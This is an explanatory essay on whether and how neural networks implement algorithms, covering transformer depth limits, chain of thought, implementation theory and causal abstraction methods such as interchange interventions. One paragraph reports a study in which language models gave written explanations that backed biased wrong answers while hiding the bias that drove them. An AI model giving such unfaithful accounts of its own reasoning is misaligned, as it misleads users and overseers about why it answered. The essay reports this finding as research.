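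Simon illustrated this with a building. Its outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building. Over a short period, an engineer can study each room as if the others did not exist. Over a longer period, the engineer must consider the other rooms, but needs only one average temperature for each.

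William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), examined how scientists use this idea. A biologist typically breaks an activity into simpler operations (decomposition) and then assigns each operation to a part (localization). Both strategies assume that the system is at least nearly decomposable. As the interactions between parts become more important than what happens inside each one, studying a part alone reveals less. Bechtel and Richardson used connectionist networks as an example of how localization can fail, because many units may perform a task together without any of them performing a recognisable piece of it.

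A layer in which every unit connects to every unit in the next can look like a system of this kind without being one, because connections only show which units can affect one another. If training leaves most of the weights between two groups of units close to zero, those groups may be nearly independent.

The apparent mixing can also come from looking at individual units when the quantities are separate only in combinations of units. Suppose one unit's activation is x + y and another's is x − y. Changing x changes both activations, so neither unit represents x alone. But half the sum of the two activations is x, and half their difference is y.

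### Do trained networks lack task-level steps?

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording gave a well-known argument for pessimism in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's millions of weights contain its knowledge of what many types of object look like. They concluded that the code is far easier to understand than the trained weights or the responses of individual units. They conjectured that brains are similar, and recommended that neuroscientists concentrate on learning and development.

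Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins also looked beyond individual units in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2021). They argue that we understand a system when we understand how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it. These include the task for which evolution or training has shaped the system, because most candidate mechanisms cannot perform a difficult task. An explanation based on the task can show why a network is organised as it is without naming an operation for every part. However, the first part of their work defends neural networks as mechanistic models of the brain. Their argument makes task-level steps less necessary for understanding a network, but it gives little reason to think that the steps are absent.

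Some human abilities make it easier to imagine computing something without steps. The philosopher Nicholas Shea says that training gives a basic deep network a large set of dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs. He considers such a network a good model of how people perform some tasks automatically, without deliberate reasoning. For instance, most people cannot name any intermediate conclusions they reached when recognising a friend's face.

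Lillicrap and Kording's argument from size has a gap, because a short procedure can draw on a large body of knowledge. A telephone directory for a big city contains millions of digits that nobody could summarise in a page, but the method for finding a number in it takes one sentence to describe. Millions of weights might likewise hold many facts that the network uses in a few simple steps. The comparison shows that counting weights is the wrong way to find out whether a network works like this. It does not prove that networks do, since a directory keeps its entries separate from the method of looking them up, while a network's weights serve both purposes.

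Failure to find steps is also weak evidence that there are none, as Pylyshyn accepted in the case of the mind's primitives. Researchers have found parts with recognisable functions in some trained networks, so training can produce them. A single network may compute in steps for some tasks and not for others. Adding two numbers involves well-known intermediate quantities, such as carries, that a researcher can look for. Recognising a chair has no agreed list of sub-steps, so it is harder to say what would count as finding them or failing to find them.

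### How many steps fit in one forward pass?

In a single pass, a network's depth limits how many operations it can perform in sequence, with each using the result of the one before. A 100-layer network applies its layers in 100 successive steps whether its input is ten words or ten thousand. Wider layers can do more work in parallel, but they don't allow a longer sequence of dependent operations.

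Some tasks that seem to need a long chain of steps can be done without one. Suppose a light is initially off, and a list records whether someone flipped the switch at each of several moments. One way to find out whether the light ends up on is to go through the list in order, updating the light's state after each flip. A faster way is to count all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd. Network C does this for a list of two moments.

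Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) that a transformer can reproduce the result of running any finite automaton (one with a fixed number of states) with far fewer layers than the automaton has steps. For an input of length T, a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of T is always enough. They also trained transformers that found such shortcuts, although the solutions tended to be brittle on inputs unlike those in training. A network can therefore give the same answers as a step-by-step process without passing through the same sequence of states.

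Rearranging five cups is a harder case. Each instruction in a list puts the cups into a new order, and the task is to find the final order. The obvious method applies the instructions one at a time. A parallel method combines each pair of neighbouring instructions into one, since two successive rearrangements are equivalent to a single rearrangement. This turns 1,024 instructions into 512, then 256, and after ten rounds into one. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers.

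William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) for transformers whose numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. A circuit of threshold gates with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates can compute anything that such a transformer can compute in one forward pass. A threshold gate comes on when enough of its inputs are on, much like a McCulloch-Pitts neuron. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Reordering five cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, where depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes differ, as is generally assumed, no such transformer of fixed depth can solve the five-cup problem for lists of every length in a single pass. With four cups or fewer, a fixed depth is enough because the problem has a special mathematical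 structure.

These results apply to inputs that grow without limit. A transformer with enough layers can handle inputs of any particular length, so the theorem does not imply that a given language model will fail on a list of 20 instructions.

### What written steps add

A language model can get around the depth limit by writing out intermediate results. It produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. For the five cups, the model can write down the order after each instruction, so each pass needs to apply only one rearrangement to the latest order, however long the list of instructions is.

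Written tokens make the longer chain possible. A transformer can reuse saved activations from earlier positions, but at each layer a position can only use what earlier positions had computed by the layer below. A chain of dependent operations through saved activations therefore cannot be longer than the number of layers. Choosing a token feeds a result from the top of the network back in at the bottom, where every layer can work on it. With 100 layers and 1,000 written tokens, up to about 100,000 layer operations can follow one another.

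In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal measured how much transformers gain from a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows linearly, a suitably designed transformer can reproduce any finite automaton and so solve the five-cup problem. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

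In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer of fixed depth can use T written steps to solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve, provided that its lists of activations grow slowly with the input's length. Each pass writes the output of one gate. A model could add two four-bit numbers by writing the outputs of the adder's 17 gates in order, which would make the circuit's decomposition visible as a sequence of steps. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, including combining rearrangements, written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for networks with few layers.

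The theorems show that suitable weights exist. They don't show that training will find them, or that the sentences a model writes describe how it reaches its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested the second point in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written explanations supported the wrong answers but rarely mentioned that the example answers were all A.

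Written tokens can help even when they have no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained transformers to write rows of dots before answering. On two algorithmic tasks, these models solved problems that they could not solve when they answered immediately, although they learned to do so only with very specific training. Any useful steps were in the activations, where the dots gave the network extra positions to compute in parallel. The dots could not lengthen the chain of dependent operations, because a row of dots carries no result from one pass to the next.

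### A forward pass as a primitive step

Under Piccinini's 2007 definition, a language model that generates text by a rule performs a digital computation, although he does not draw this conclusion in these works. Tokens meet his conditions for digits, so a text is a string of digits. Tokens come in a finite number of types (50,257 in OpenAI's GPT-2), the network receives the same initial list of numbers for every token of a given type, and changing the order of the tokens can change the output. Many language models choose each token partly at random, using probabilities that the network calculates, but this need not disqualify them, because Piccinini allowed in 2003 that the output of a primitive component can depend on its input probabilistically.

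A network generates text in steps, since each forward pass adds one digit to the string. But if the activations inside a pass are not digits, the pass contains no simpler digital computations, so it would be a primitive operation even though it may involve billions of multiplications. A model that writes out column addition would then follow an algorithm across passes but produce each digit in a single computational step. The crank calculator that adds a whole number in one turn also has a primitive operation of this kind, though a much simpler one.

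This conclusion depends heavily on the restriction to digits. Under Piccinini's broader definition, a layer that transforms graded values by a rule can also compute, so a pass breaks into at least as many computations as the network has layers. If the chips count as part of the system, there are also simpler digital computations everywhere, as with network C on a laptop.

Pylyshyn's complexity test gives a different result again. It rules out primitives whose time or memory use varies with the input, so a standard transformer's forward pass is not primitive, even if nobody can identify a meaningful step inside it. Each layer compares the newest position with every earlier one, which takes ten times as many comparisons for 10,000 tokens as for 1,000. The work and memory therefore increase with the length of the input, although the number of layers stays the same.

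Models can also take repeated steps without writing tokens between them. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a model to use the final list of activations from one pass directly as an input to the next. This lengthens the chain of dependent operations, as writing tokens does, but the intermediate results are graded values instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

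## What does it take for a network to implement an algorithm?

It is easy to see that network A, the XOR network, implements an algorithm that checks for "at least one, but not both", because each hidden unit represents one of the two conditions. Trained networks seldom have units that correspond so neatly to an algorithm's steps, so we need a definition to decide whether they implement one. On the simplest definition, a system implements an algorithm if its states map onto the algorithm's states and the two go through matching sequences.

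### Why a matching sequence is not enough

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, on a definition of this kind, even a rock implements every finite automaton that takes no input. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers works through Putnam's example of an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, for seven minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings always affect it slightly. If s₁ to s₇ are its states during the seven successive minutes, Putnam maps s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ to A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ to B. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

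Chalmers objected that this mapping covers only what happened to the rock during those seven minutes, while an automaton's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. To implement the rule "A is followed by B", a system must reliably move to a state that counts as B whenever it is in a state that counts as A, however it got there. If a cloud had blocked the sun at 12:03, the rock would have been in some other state, which Putnam's mapping doesn't cover. The system must also implement the rules that the automaton never uses on a particular run. If one of these is "C is followed by D", the system needs a physical state that counts as C and would lead to one that counts as D.

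This stricter requirement is still easy to meet. Chalmers proved that a system implements every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock (a part that reliably goes through a long series of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position someone sets). Each physical state consists of a clock reading and a dial position. With the dial at 1, successive clock readings stand for the states the automaton visits from its usual starting state. With the dial at 2, they stand for the states it would visit if it started from a state not yet covered, and so on until every state has a counterpart. The statements about what would happen are all true, but only because the clock would keep advancing.

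### Automata with separate parts

The clock and dial implement the automaton because each of the automaton's states is a single label with no internal structure. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993, published in 2012), Chalmers used a more demanding format, the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of components, each with finitely many possible values. A rule for each component determines its next value from the whole current list and the input. To implement the automaton, a system must have a separate part for each component, and these parts must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values.

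A counter that goes from 0 to 3 and then starts again can be described with four unstructured states or with two binary digits. A knob that clicks through four positions implements the first version. In the second version, the right digit changes at every step, and the left digit changes whenever the right digit was 1. Two switches could implement this version if they were connected in the right way. If someone jammed the right switch at 0, the left switch would stop changing, as expected from the rules. The knob has no separate part for each digit that someone could jam in this way.

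Chalmers suggested that each component should correspond to a distinct physical region, though he allowed that there might be other ways to specify independence. His suggestion would rule out treating the knob as having two components, one for whether its position is in the upper half and one for whether its position is odd.

The requirement becomes very strict as the number of components grows. An automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and a system must have the correct next state for every one of them. Chalmers concluded that very few physical systems implement any given complex computation. One system can still implement several computations, as his desktop computer did when it ran a text editor and a clock program. People may choose which of these to study, but whether the computer implements each one is an objective question.

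Chalmers included neural networks among the systems that this format can describe, but the format has two drawbacks for finding an algorithm inside a network. Its rules can be arbitrarily complicated, so an automaton could add two long numbers in a single transition, with no intermediate steps. It also requires distinct regions, which rules out some quantities that a network appears to use. For example, two units with activations x + y and x − y carry both x and y, but neither quantity has its own unit.

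### Algorithms as causal models

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) keeps Chalmers's idea that implementing an algorithm means sharing its causal structure, but defines shared structure differently. It describes both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function, called its mechanism, that calculates its value from the values of other variables.

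Their main example is the hierarchical equality task, which asks whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. For example, it is yes for "circle, square" and "star, moon", because the objects differ in both pairs, but no for "circle, square" and "star, star".

In the simplest version, each object is a 0 or a 1, and a circuit of three XNOR gates can solve the task. An XNOR gate returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. Gate B₁ compares inputs A₁ and A₂, gate B₂ compares inputs A₃ and A₄, and gate C compares the outputs of B₁ and B₂. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ returns 0, B₂ returns 1, and C returns 0, so the answer is no.

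An intervention changes a model's mechanisms. The most basic kind replaces a mechanism with a fixed value, as when the engineer held the adder's carry wire at 0. If we hold B₂ at 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C copies B₁. A causal model therefore specifies both what normally happens and what would happen if someone changed its variables.

A detailed model and a simpler one match if interventions on the two have corresponding effects:

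τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level model, such as a network, and H is the high-level model, such as the circuit. L_i is the network after an intervention i. "Run" gives the values of all of a model's variables after it runs. The function τ (tau) translates the network's values into values for the algorithm's variables, and ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. H_ω(i) is therefore the algorithm after the corresponding intervention.

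An experimenter can change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change and then run the algorithm. Both routes must give the same values for every intervention that ω covers. Some states of the network may have no translation, but every state of the algorithm must have at least one counterpart in the network.

Because τ can be almost any function, Geiger, Harding and Icard also define a stricter kind of match called constructive abstraction. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of units, and a rule determines the variable's value from the activations in that group. No unit belongs to more than one group, and some may belong to none. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that every such match combines three kinds of simplification: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and treating several values as the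 same.

### A network with thirteen variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of a network that the XNOR circuit matches in this way. It has four inputs (x₁ to x₄), two hidden layers of four units each (h₁ to h₄ and k₁ to k₄), and one output (y). Every unit after the inputs uses the ReLU activation function, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into 0.

The units of the first hidden layer calculate x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃. If the first two inputs match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is positive, and h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference. The units h₃ and h₄ do the same for the other pair. Calling the two differences d₁ and d₂, the second hidden layer calculates d₁ − d₂, d₂ − d₁, d₁ and d₂, again with ReLU. The output unit adds k₁ and k₂ and subtracts 0.99 times each of k₃ and k₄:

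y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂)

An output of 0 means that the pairs show the same relation, and a positive output means that they do not.

With inputs of 0 and 1, the last two terms are unnecessary, because |d₁ − d₂| is already 0 when both pairs match or both differ. They are needed when differences vary in size. If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 3, both pairs differ, but |d₁ − d₂| is 1. Subtracting 4.95 makes the sum negative, so the output is correctly 0. If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 0, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which is correctly positive.

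The last two weights must be −0.99, because with weights of +0.99 the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give an output of 1.98 and the wrong answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built the original example from a larger network that encodes each shape with two numbers, and that network subtracts the corresponding terms in the same way.

An experimenter can use an interchange intervention to test whether the circuit describes this network. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, while giving some of its units the activations they would have on another input, the source. Suppose the base is (1, 0, 1, 1), and h₁ and h₂ take their activations from the source (0, 0, 1, 0), whose first two items match. The corresponding intervention in the circuit sets B₁ to 1, its value on the source.

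| Run | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Circuit's B₁ | Circuit's B₂ | Circuit's C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with the source's first-pair values | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct answer is no for both the base and the source, but the swap changes the network's answer to yes. The circuit predicts this change, because the run now combines a matching first pair from the source with a matching second pair from the base. A network that copied the source's answer would still answer no.

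The same run satisfies the equation. The intervention i fixes the four inputs at (1, 0, 1, 1) and sets h₁ and h₂ to 0. Its counterpart ω(i) fixes A₁ to A₄ at the same values and sets B₁ to 1. The translation τ drops k₁ to k₄, maps each equal pair of activations in the first hidden layer to 1, and maps the output of 0 to C = 1. Both sides of the equation give (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄, B₁, B₂ and C.

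The match here is complete, whereas one successful swap would be weak evidence. After the first hidden layer, the network uses only d₁ and d₂, which are always 0 for a matching pair of binary inputs and 1 for a differing pair. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used a program to check the match for the larger network, which has three possible shapes and therefore 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one intermediate value, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* had already given a proof of this kind in 2021 for a small network and a simple algorithm.

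Interchange interventions use only activations that the network produces on some input. This rules out setting h₁ to 7 and h₂ to 3, for example, because one of them is 0 on every input. The circuit makes no prediction about such a combination.

### Which algorithms can the test tell apart?

The test can distinguish the two XOR procedures described earlier. In network B, both hidden units are off whether p and q are both on or both off. Its hidden layer therefore cannot carry a variable for "both inputs are on", so network B does not match network A's algorithm, "at least one, but not both".

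Morrison's two procedures, 2x+2 and 2(x+1), are harder to separate. If an activation carries 2x, we could equally read it as carrying x + 1, because each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other. Replacing that activation with the value it takes on input 1 changes the output to 4, as both procedures predict. Causal abstraction specifies which variables depend on which but leaves some freedom in naming their values, so it counts the network as implementing both procedures unless we further restrict how to read those values.

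### When variables share the same units

A constructive abstraction requires separate groups of units for separate variables, so it has the same problem with x + y and x − y as Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a translation before the grouping. A translation re-describes a model's values with an invertible function, so it loses no information. Researchers often call such a function an alignment map when they apply it to a network's activations.

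Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that computes the AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The model rotates the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees around the origin and stores the new coordinates in its intermediate variables. The input (1, 0) becomes about (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) becomes about (0.34, 0.94). The output mechanism rotates the point back, adds its coordinates and returns 1 if the sum is 2.

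Suppose an experimenter wants to combine x₁ from the base (1, 0) with x₂ from the source (0, 1). The result should match the input (1, 1), for which AND returns 1. Copying the second intermediate value from the source gives (0.94, 0.94). Rotated back, these coordinates add up to about 1.77 instead of 2, so the model returns 0. By this test, the intermediate variables don't carry x₁ and x₂.

A distributed interchange intervention makes the swap in the rotated-back coordinates instead. The experimenter rotates the base and source activations back to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating this point forward gives (1.28, 0.60). When the model continues from these activations, it returns 1, as the algorithm predicts. The two variables share both units, but the experimenter can still change either one without changing the other.

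Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction under translation of the system. This means the system can be translated so that separate groups of variables correspond to the algorithm's variables and interventions have matching effects. They first present this as a necessary condition and later accept it as a suitable minimal account of implementation.

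### Interventions that change a mechanism

Changing a translated variable may require a more complicated operation than setting a unit to a fixed value. Geiger, Harding and Icard use the term "interventional" for any operation that turns one causal model into another with the same variables. They require the interventionals used in a match to combine as ordinary interventions do. The order of two operations must not matter if they target different variables, and the later one must replace the earlier one if they target the same variable.

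Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of an operation that sets one digit of a number. Setting the tens digit of 342 to 7 gives 372. Setting the ones digit to 5 as well gives 375, and the order of the two operations doesn't matter. If the tens digit is then set to 8, the 8 replaces the 7. The tens digit therefore behaves like a variable in its own right, even though the model stores only whole numbers, not separate digits. Flipping a binary value does not behave like this, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

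Even with these rules, translation can produce odd results. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the equality task. Its variable D₁ compares the first pair, but changing D₁ has no effect on the answer, because D₂ computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs and C copies D₂. So this circuit does not seem to solve the task by comparing the results of two comparisons.

However, an invertible translation turns it into the original circuit. The translation keeps D₁ as B₁ and defines B₂ as the XNOR of D₁ and D₂. D₂ is 1 exactly when the two pairs show the same relation, so comparing it with D₁, the result for the first pair, recovers the result for the second. To imitate setting B₁ to 1, an experimenter must set D₁ to 1 and also replace D₂'s mechanism with one that compares only A₃ and A₄, which would ordinarily count as rewiring the circuit.

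Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the intuition that the second circuit does not really implement the algorithm of the first. They attribute it to what people expect of a good explanation, and hold that a system can implement an algorithm that doesn't usefully explain what the system does. A reader who wants implementation to reveal how a system works will probably prefer to restrict which translations are allowed. The choice matters because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted alignment maps, almost any network matches any algorithm for its task.

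### Testing trained networks

Researchers designed the networks above to have the structure they were looking for. Hierarchical equality is also a good test for trained networks, because psychologists have long used it to study abstract thought. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, humans and chimpanzees can do the task, but pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can. Children as young as two can do it with some explicit symbolic support. Some researchers argued that such tasks require a symbolic system, and that neural networks would not generalise correctly to new objects.

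Atticus Geiger and colleagues found that networks trained by ordinary backpropagation can generalise on such tasks, but only when the inputs use distributed representations, in which a pattern over several units stands for each object instead of a single dedicated unit. This raised the question of whether the networks had learned the procedure psychologists had proposed, which is to compare the items in each pair and then compare the results.

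Looking at the trained weights did not answer the question, and Geiger's group did not find a constructive abstraction that assigned separate sets of hidden units to the two comparisons. But they did find a match with the algorithm when they rotated the activation space of a hidden layer. (This space has one dimension for each unit in the layer, so every possible pattern of activation is a point in it.) In the new coordinates, one group of dimensions carried the result for the first pair, and another group carried the result for the second.

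They found the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search. A researcher starts with a trained network, a proposed algorithm and a layer to examine, and decides how many dimensions to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. The search begins with an arbitrary rotation and runs distributed interchange interventions on many combinations of base and source inputs. For each intervention, the algorithm predicts the output. The search then adjusts the rotation slightly to bring the network's outputs closer to these predictions, and repeats. It doesn't change the network's weights.

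Rotation is a limited kind of translation because it changes the axes without stretching or bending the space. A successful search therefore indicates that the network's variables lie along directions that span several units, like x and y in the earlier example. But the search uses the algorithm's predictions to choose a rotation, so it might find one that works only for the inputs it used. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that this risk grows with more powerful search methods. Testing the rotation on new inputs is one way to detect the problem.

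### Measuring the match

Researchers usually report the result as interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and the measure equals the network's accuracy on the task. When the base and the source differ, it also measures whether the proposed intermediate variables have the right effects.

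The two measures can differ widely, as the circuit that ignores D₁ shows. Its ordinary accuracy is 100%. Suppose an experimenter tests whether D₁ plays the role of B₁ by swapping D₁'s values between all possible combinations of binary inputs. The swaps never change the circuit's output, but the corresponding swaps of B₁ change the algorithm's output whenever the first pairs of the base and source show different relations, which happens half the time. The interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore 50%, no better than guessing on a task with two equally common answers.

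*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an accuracy of 100% means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network. This applies only to the interventions measured, so perfect accuracy on a sample of swaps does not show what would happen on the others. Accuracy is usually lower for large networks, and researchers then call the algorithm an approximate abstraction of the network.

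The accuracy also depends on the kind of alignment map. In the original experiments on hierarchical equality, the first hidden layer was easier to match to the proposed algorithms than later layers. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiments with more flexible maps, this difference disappeared. A layer that scores low when the search is limited to rotations may therefore still hold the information an algorithm needs, but in a form that no rotation can isolate.

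### Is computational explanation causal?

All of this assumes that explaining a system computationally means identifying part of its causal structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard state this assumption and note that Piccinini explicitly denies it in his 2015 book. His account also relies on what a component is for, which causal abstraction leaves out. If an AND gate burns out and always returns 0, a causal model of it computes a constant, while Piccinini's account still counts it as a defective AND gate.

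Someone who rejects the causal account can still learn from interchange interventions. Whichever theory of explanation is correct, the swap in the thirteen-variable network shows that h₁ and h₂ affect the answer in the same way as a comparison of the first pair would. The swap doesn't settle whether making this comparison is their function, which would depend on something like the network's design or training.

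Shagrir and Maley maintain that computation requires representation, a question that causal abstraction also leaves open. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a network's match to an algorithm can help explain what its internal states represent. They use three conditions for a state to represent a property in a particular task: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong about the property.

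Suppose the second pair of inputs to the XNOR circuit stands for two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. B₂ then carries information about whether the expressions match, and the circuit uses this information to reach its answer. If both faces are smiling but an experimenter sets B₂ to 0, the circuit treats the expressions as different and gives the wrong answer. In the thirteen-variable network, h₃ and h₄ together play the same causal role, so on this view they together represent whether the faces have the same expression.

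## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Putnam's rock matches an automaton because nothing limits how its states map onto the automaton's states. Philosophers call this a triviality argument because, if every system implements every computation, it is uninformative to say that a system implements a particular one. Causal abstraction is stricter because it requires interventions on the network and on the algorithm to have matching effects. But this requirement is also easy to meet if researchers can use any alignment map.

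### Rocks and walls

The philosopher Andrew Richmond applies Putnam's argument to addition in *How Computation Explains*. If we let a rock's states in three successive seconds stand for 5, 7 and 12, the rock has gone from the inputs 5 and 7 to their sum, as a calculator does.

In 1992, John Searle made a similar argument about a wall. He claimed that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program. He concluded that computation depends on an observer's interpretation, so it is not a physical feature that scientists could discover in a wall or a brain.

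Richmond describes two ways this would undermine computational explanation. Vision scientists explain colour vision by a brain process that contrasts the signals of different cones (the eye's colour receptors) instead of adding them up. If every brain trivially did both, neither explanation would make a prediction of its own. And if a rock performs addition just as a brain does, addition cannot explain why only the brain can do arithmetic.

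Philosophers have proposed several restrictions to block the argument. Chalmers's causal requirement excludes the rock because the rock has no separate parts that would have responded correctly to other inputs. Piccinini's account excludes it because adding is not its function, and Shagrir's excludes it because its states don't represent numbers. Choosing between algorithms in a trained network depends mostly on the causal requirement. Function and representation help less, because a network trained to add has the function of adding, and its inputs represent numbers, whichever procedure it uses.

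### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues proved that if a network and an algorithm satisfy five assumptions, some alignment map makes them match perfectly on every interchange intervention. The causal requirement therefore cannot rule out any such pairing unless the allowed maps are limited.

| Assumption | Why it is often reasonable | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could list the possible inputs as number 1, number 2 and so on | Texts and digital images meet it | Inputs that vary continuously |
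| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | Untrained transformers almost certainly meet it, if their numbers have unlimited precision | Networks that discard information |
| In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible answer | Language models seem able to produce nearly all their tokens | Some final layers make certain tokens impossible |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer | Modern networks are large | A long algorithm and a small network |
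| The network solves the task | Researchers seldom look for an algorithm in a network that fails at its task | Most networks make some mistakes |

The last assumption limits what "any algorithm" means. A network that computes 2x+2 can match every algorithm for 2x+2 that fits inside it, but not an algorithm for 3x.

The second assumption explains why interchange interventions could tell the two XOR networks apart. Network A's hidden layer has the same activations for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no map can use those activations to recover whether p alone is on. The thirteen-variable equality network also discards information, because its first hidden layer does not distinguish a pair of 0s from a pair of 1s.

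### How the proof works

Suppose a network for XOR has two hidden units that copy its inputs, p and q, and later layers that output 1 when the two activations differ by more than 0.5. Nothing in this network checks whether both inputs are on, but with a suitable map, the network still matches the algorithm "at least one, but not both", which has a variable V that is 1 when both inputs are on.

The map first gives the activations for each input a new pair of coordinates, the same number twice. The input (0, 0) gets (1, 1), (1, 0) gets (2, 2), (0, 1) gets (3, 3), and (1, 1) gets (4, 4). Either coordinate alone now identifies the input, so the first can stand for V if we count 4 as "both on" and the other numbers as "not both on". The second coordinate keeps a record of the base input.

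An interchange intervention on V takes the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the base. When the two inputs differ, the result is a pair such as (4, 2), which never occurs in an ordinary run. We can let the map turn this pair back into any unused activations, so we choose some that make the network output the answer the algorithm predicts.

| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Activations we choose |
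|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 0 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 3) | 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

We can fill in the other eight combinations in the same way to get a perfect match. This method would also work for "p alone, or q alone". In both cases, the agreement comes from the map, because whoever builds it consults the algorithm before choosing each row. Chalmers's clock and dial worked much like this, with a separate physical state prepared for each situation the automaton might be in.

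The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It works because no list, even an infinite one, can contain every real number, so there are always unused coordinates and activations left. Computers store activations with limited precision, so the theorem strictly applies only to an idealised network.

### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

A map may exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. They used the hierarchical equality task, with each of the four objects encoded as four numbers, and tested three algorithms. The first compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. The second stores only the comparison of the first pair, the third stores a copy of the first object, and both do the rest in a single step.

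They tried three kinds of alignment map on each algorithm. The simplest leaves the activations unchanged and searches for the best units to stand for each variable. A linear map can rotate or reflect the activation space. The most flexible map is an invertible neural network, which can bend and stretch the space.

The flexible map matched both algorithms that compare pairs almost perfectly in every layer, including the third, where linear maps did much worse. The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% under all three maps, about the level of guessing. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible map was too limited to find this match, because other tests suggested the hidden layers do encode the first object. A search with a powerful but finite map therefore did not match every algorithm to the network.

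An untrained network has random weights, so it has not learned any procedure for the task. In the best of five runs on untrained networks, the most complex map still reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy for the algorithm that compares both pairs. Simpler maps gradually became more accurate as the network trained.

The language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of models with published copies from many stages of training. In each test, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then continues "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the answer is the other person. Of the models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly or almost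 perfectly to untrained models of every size.

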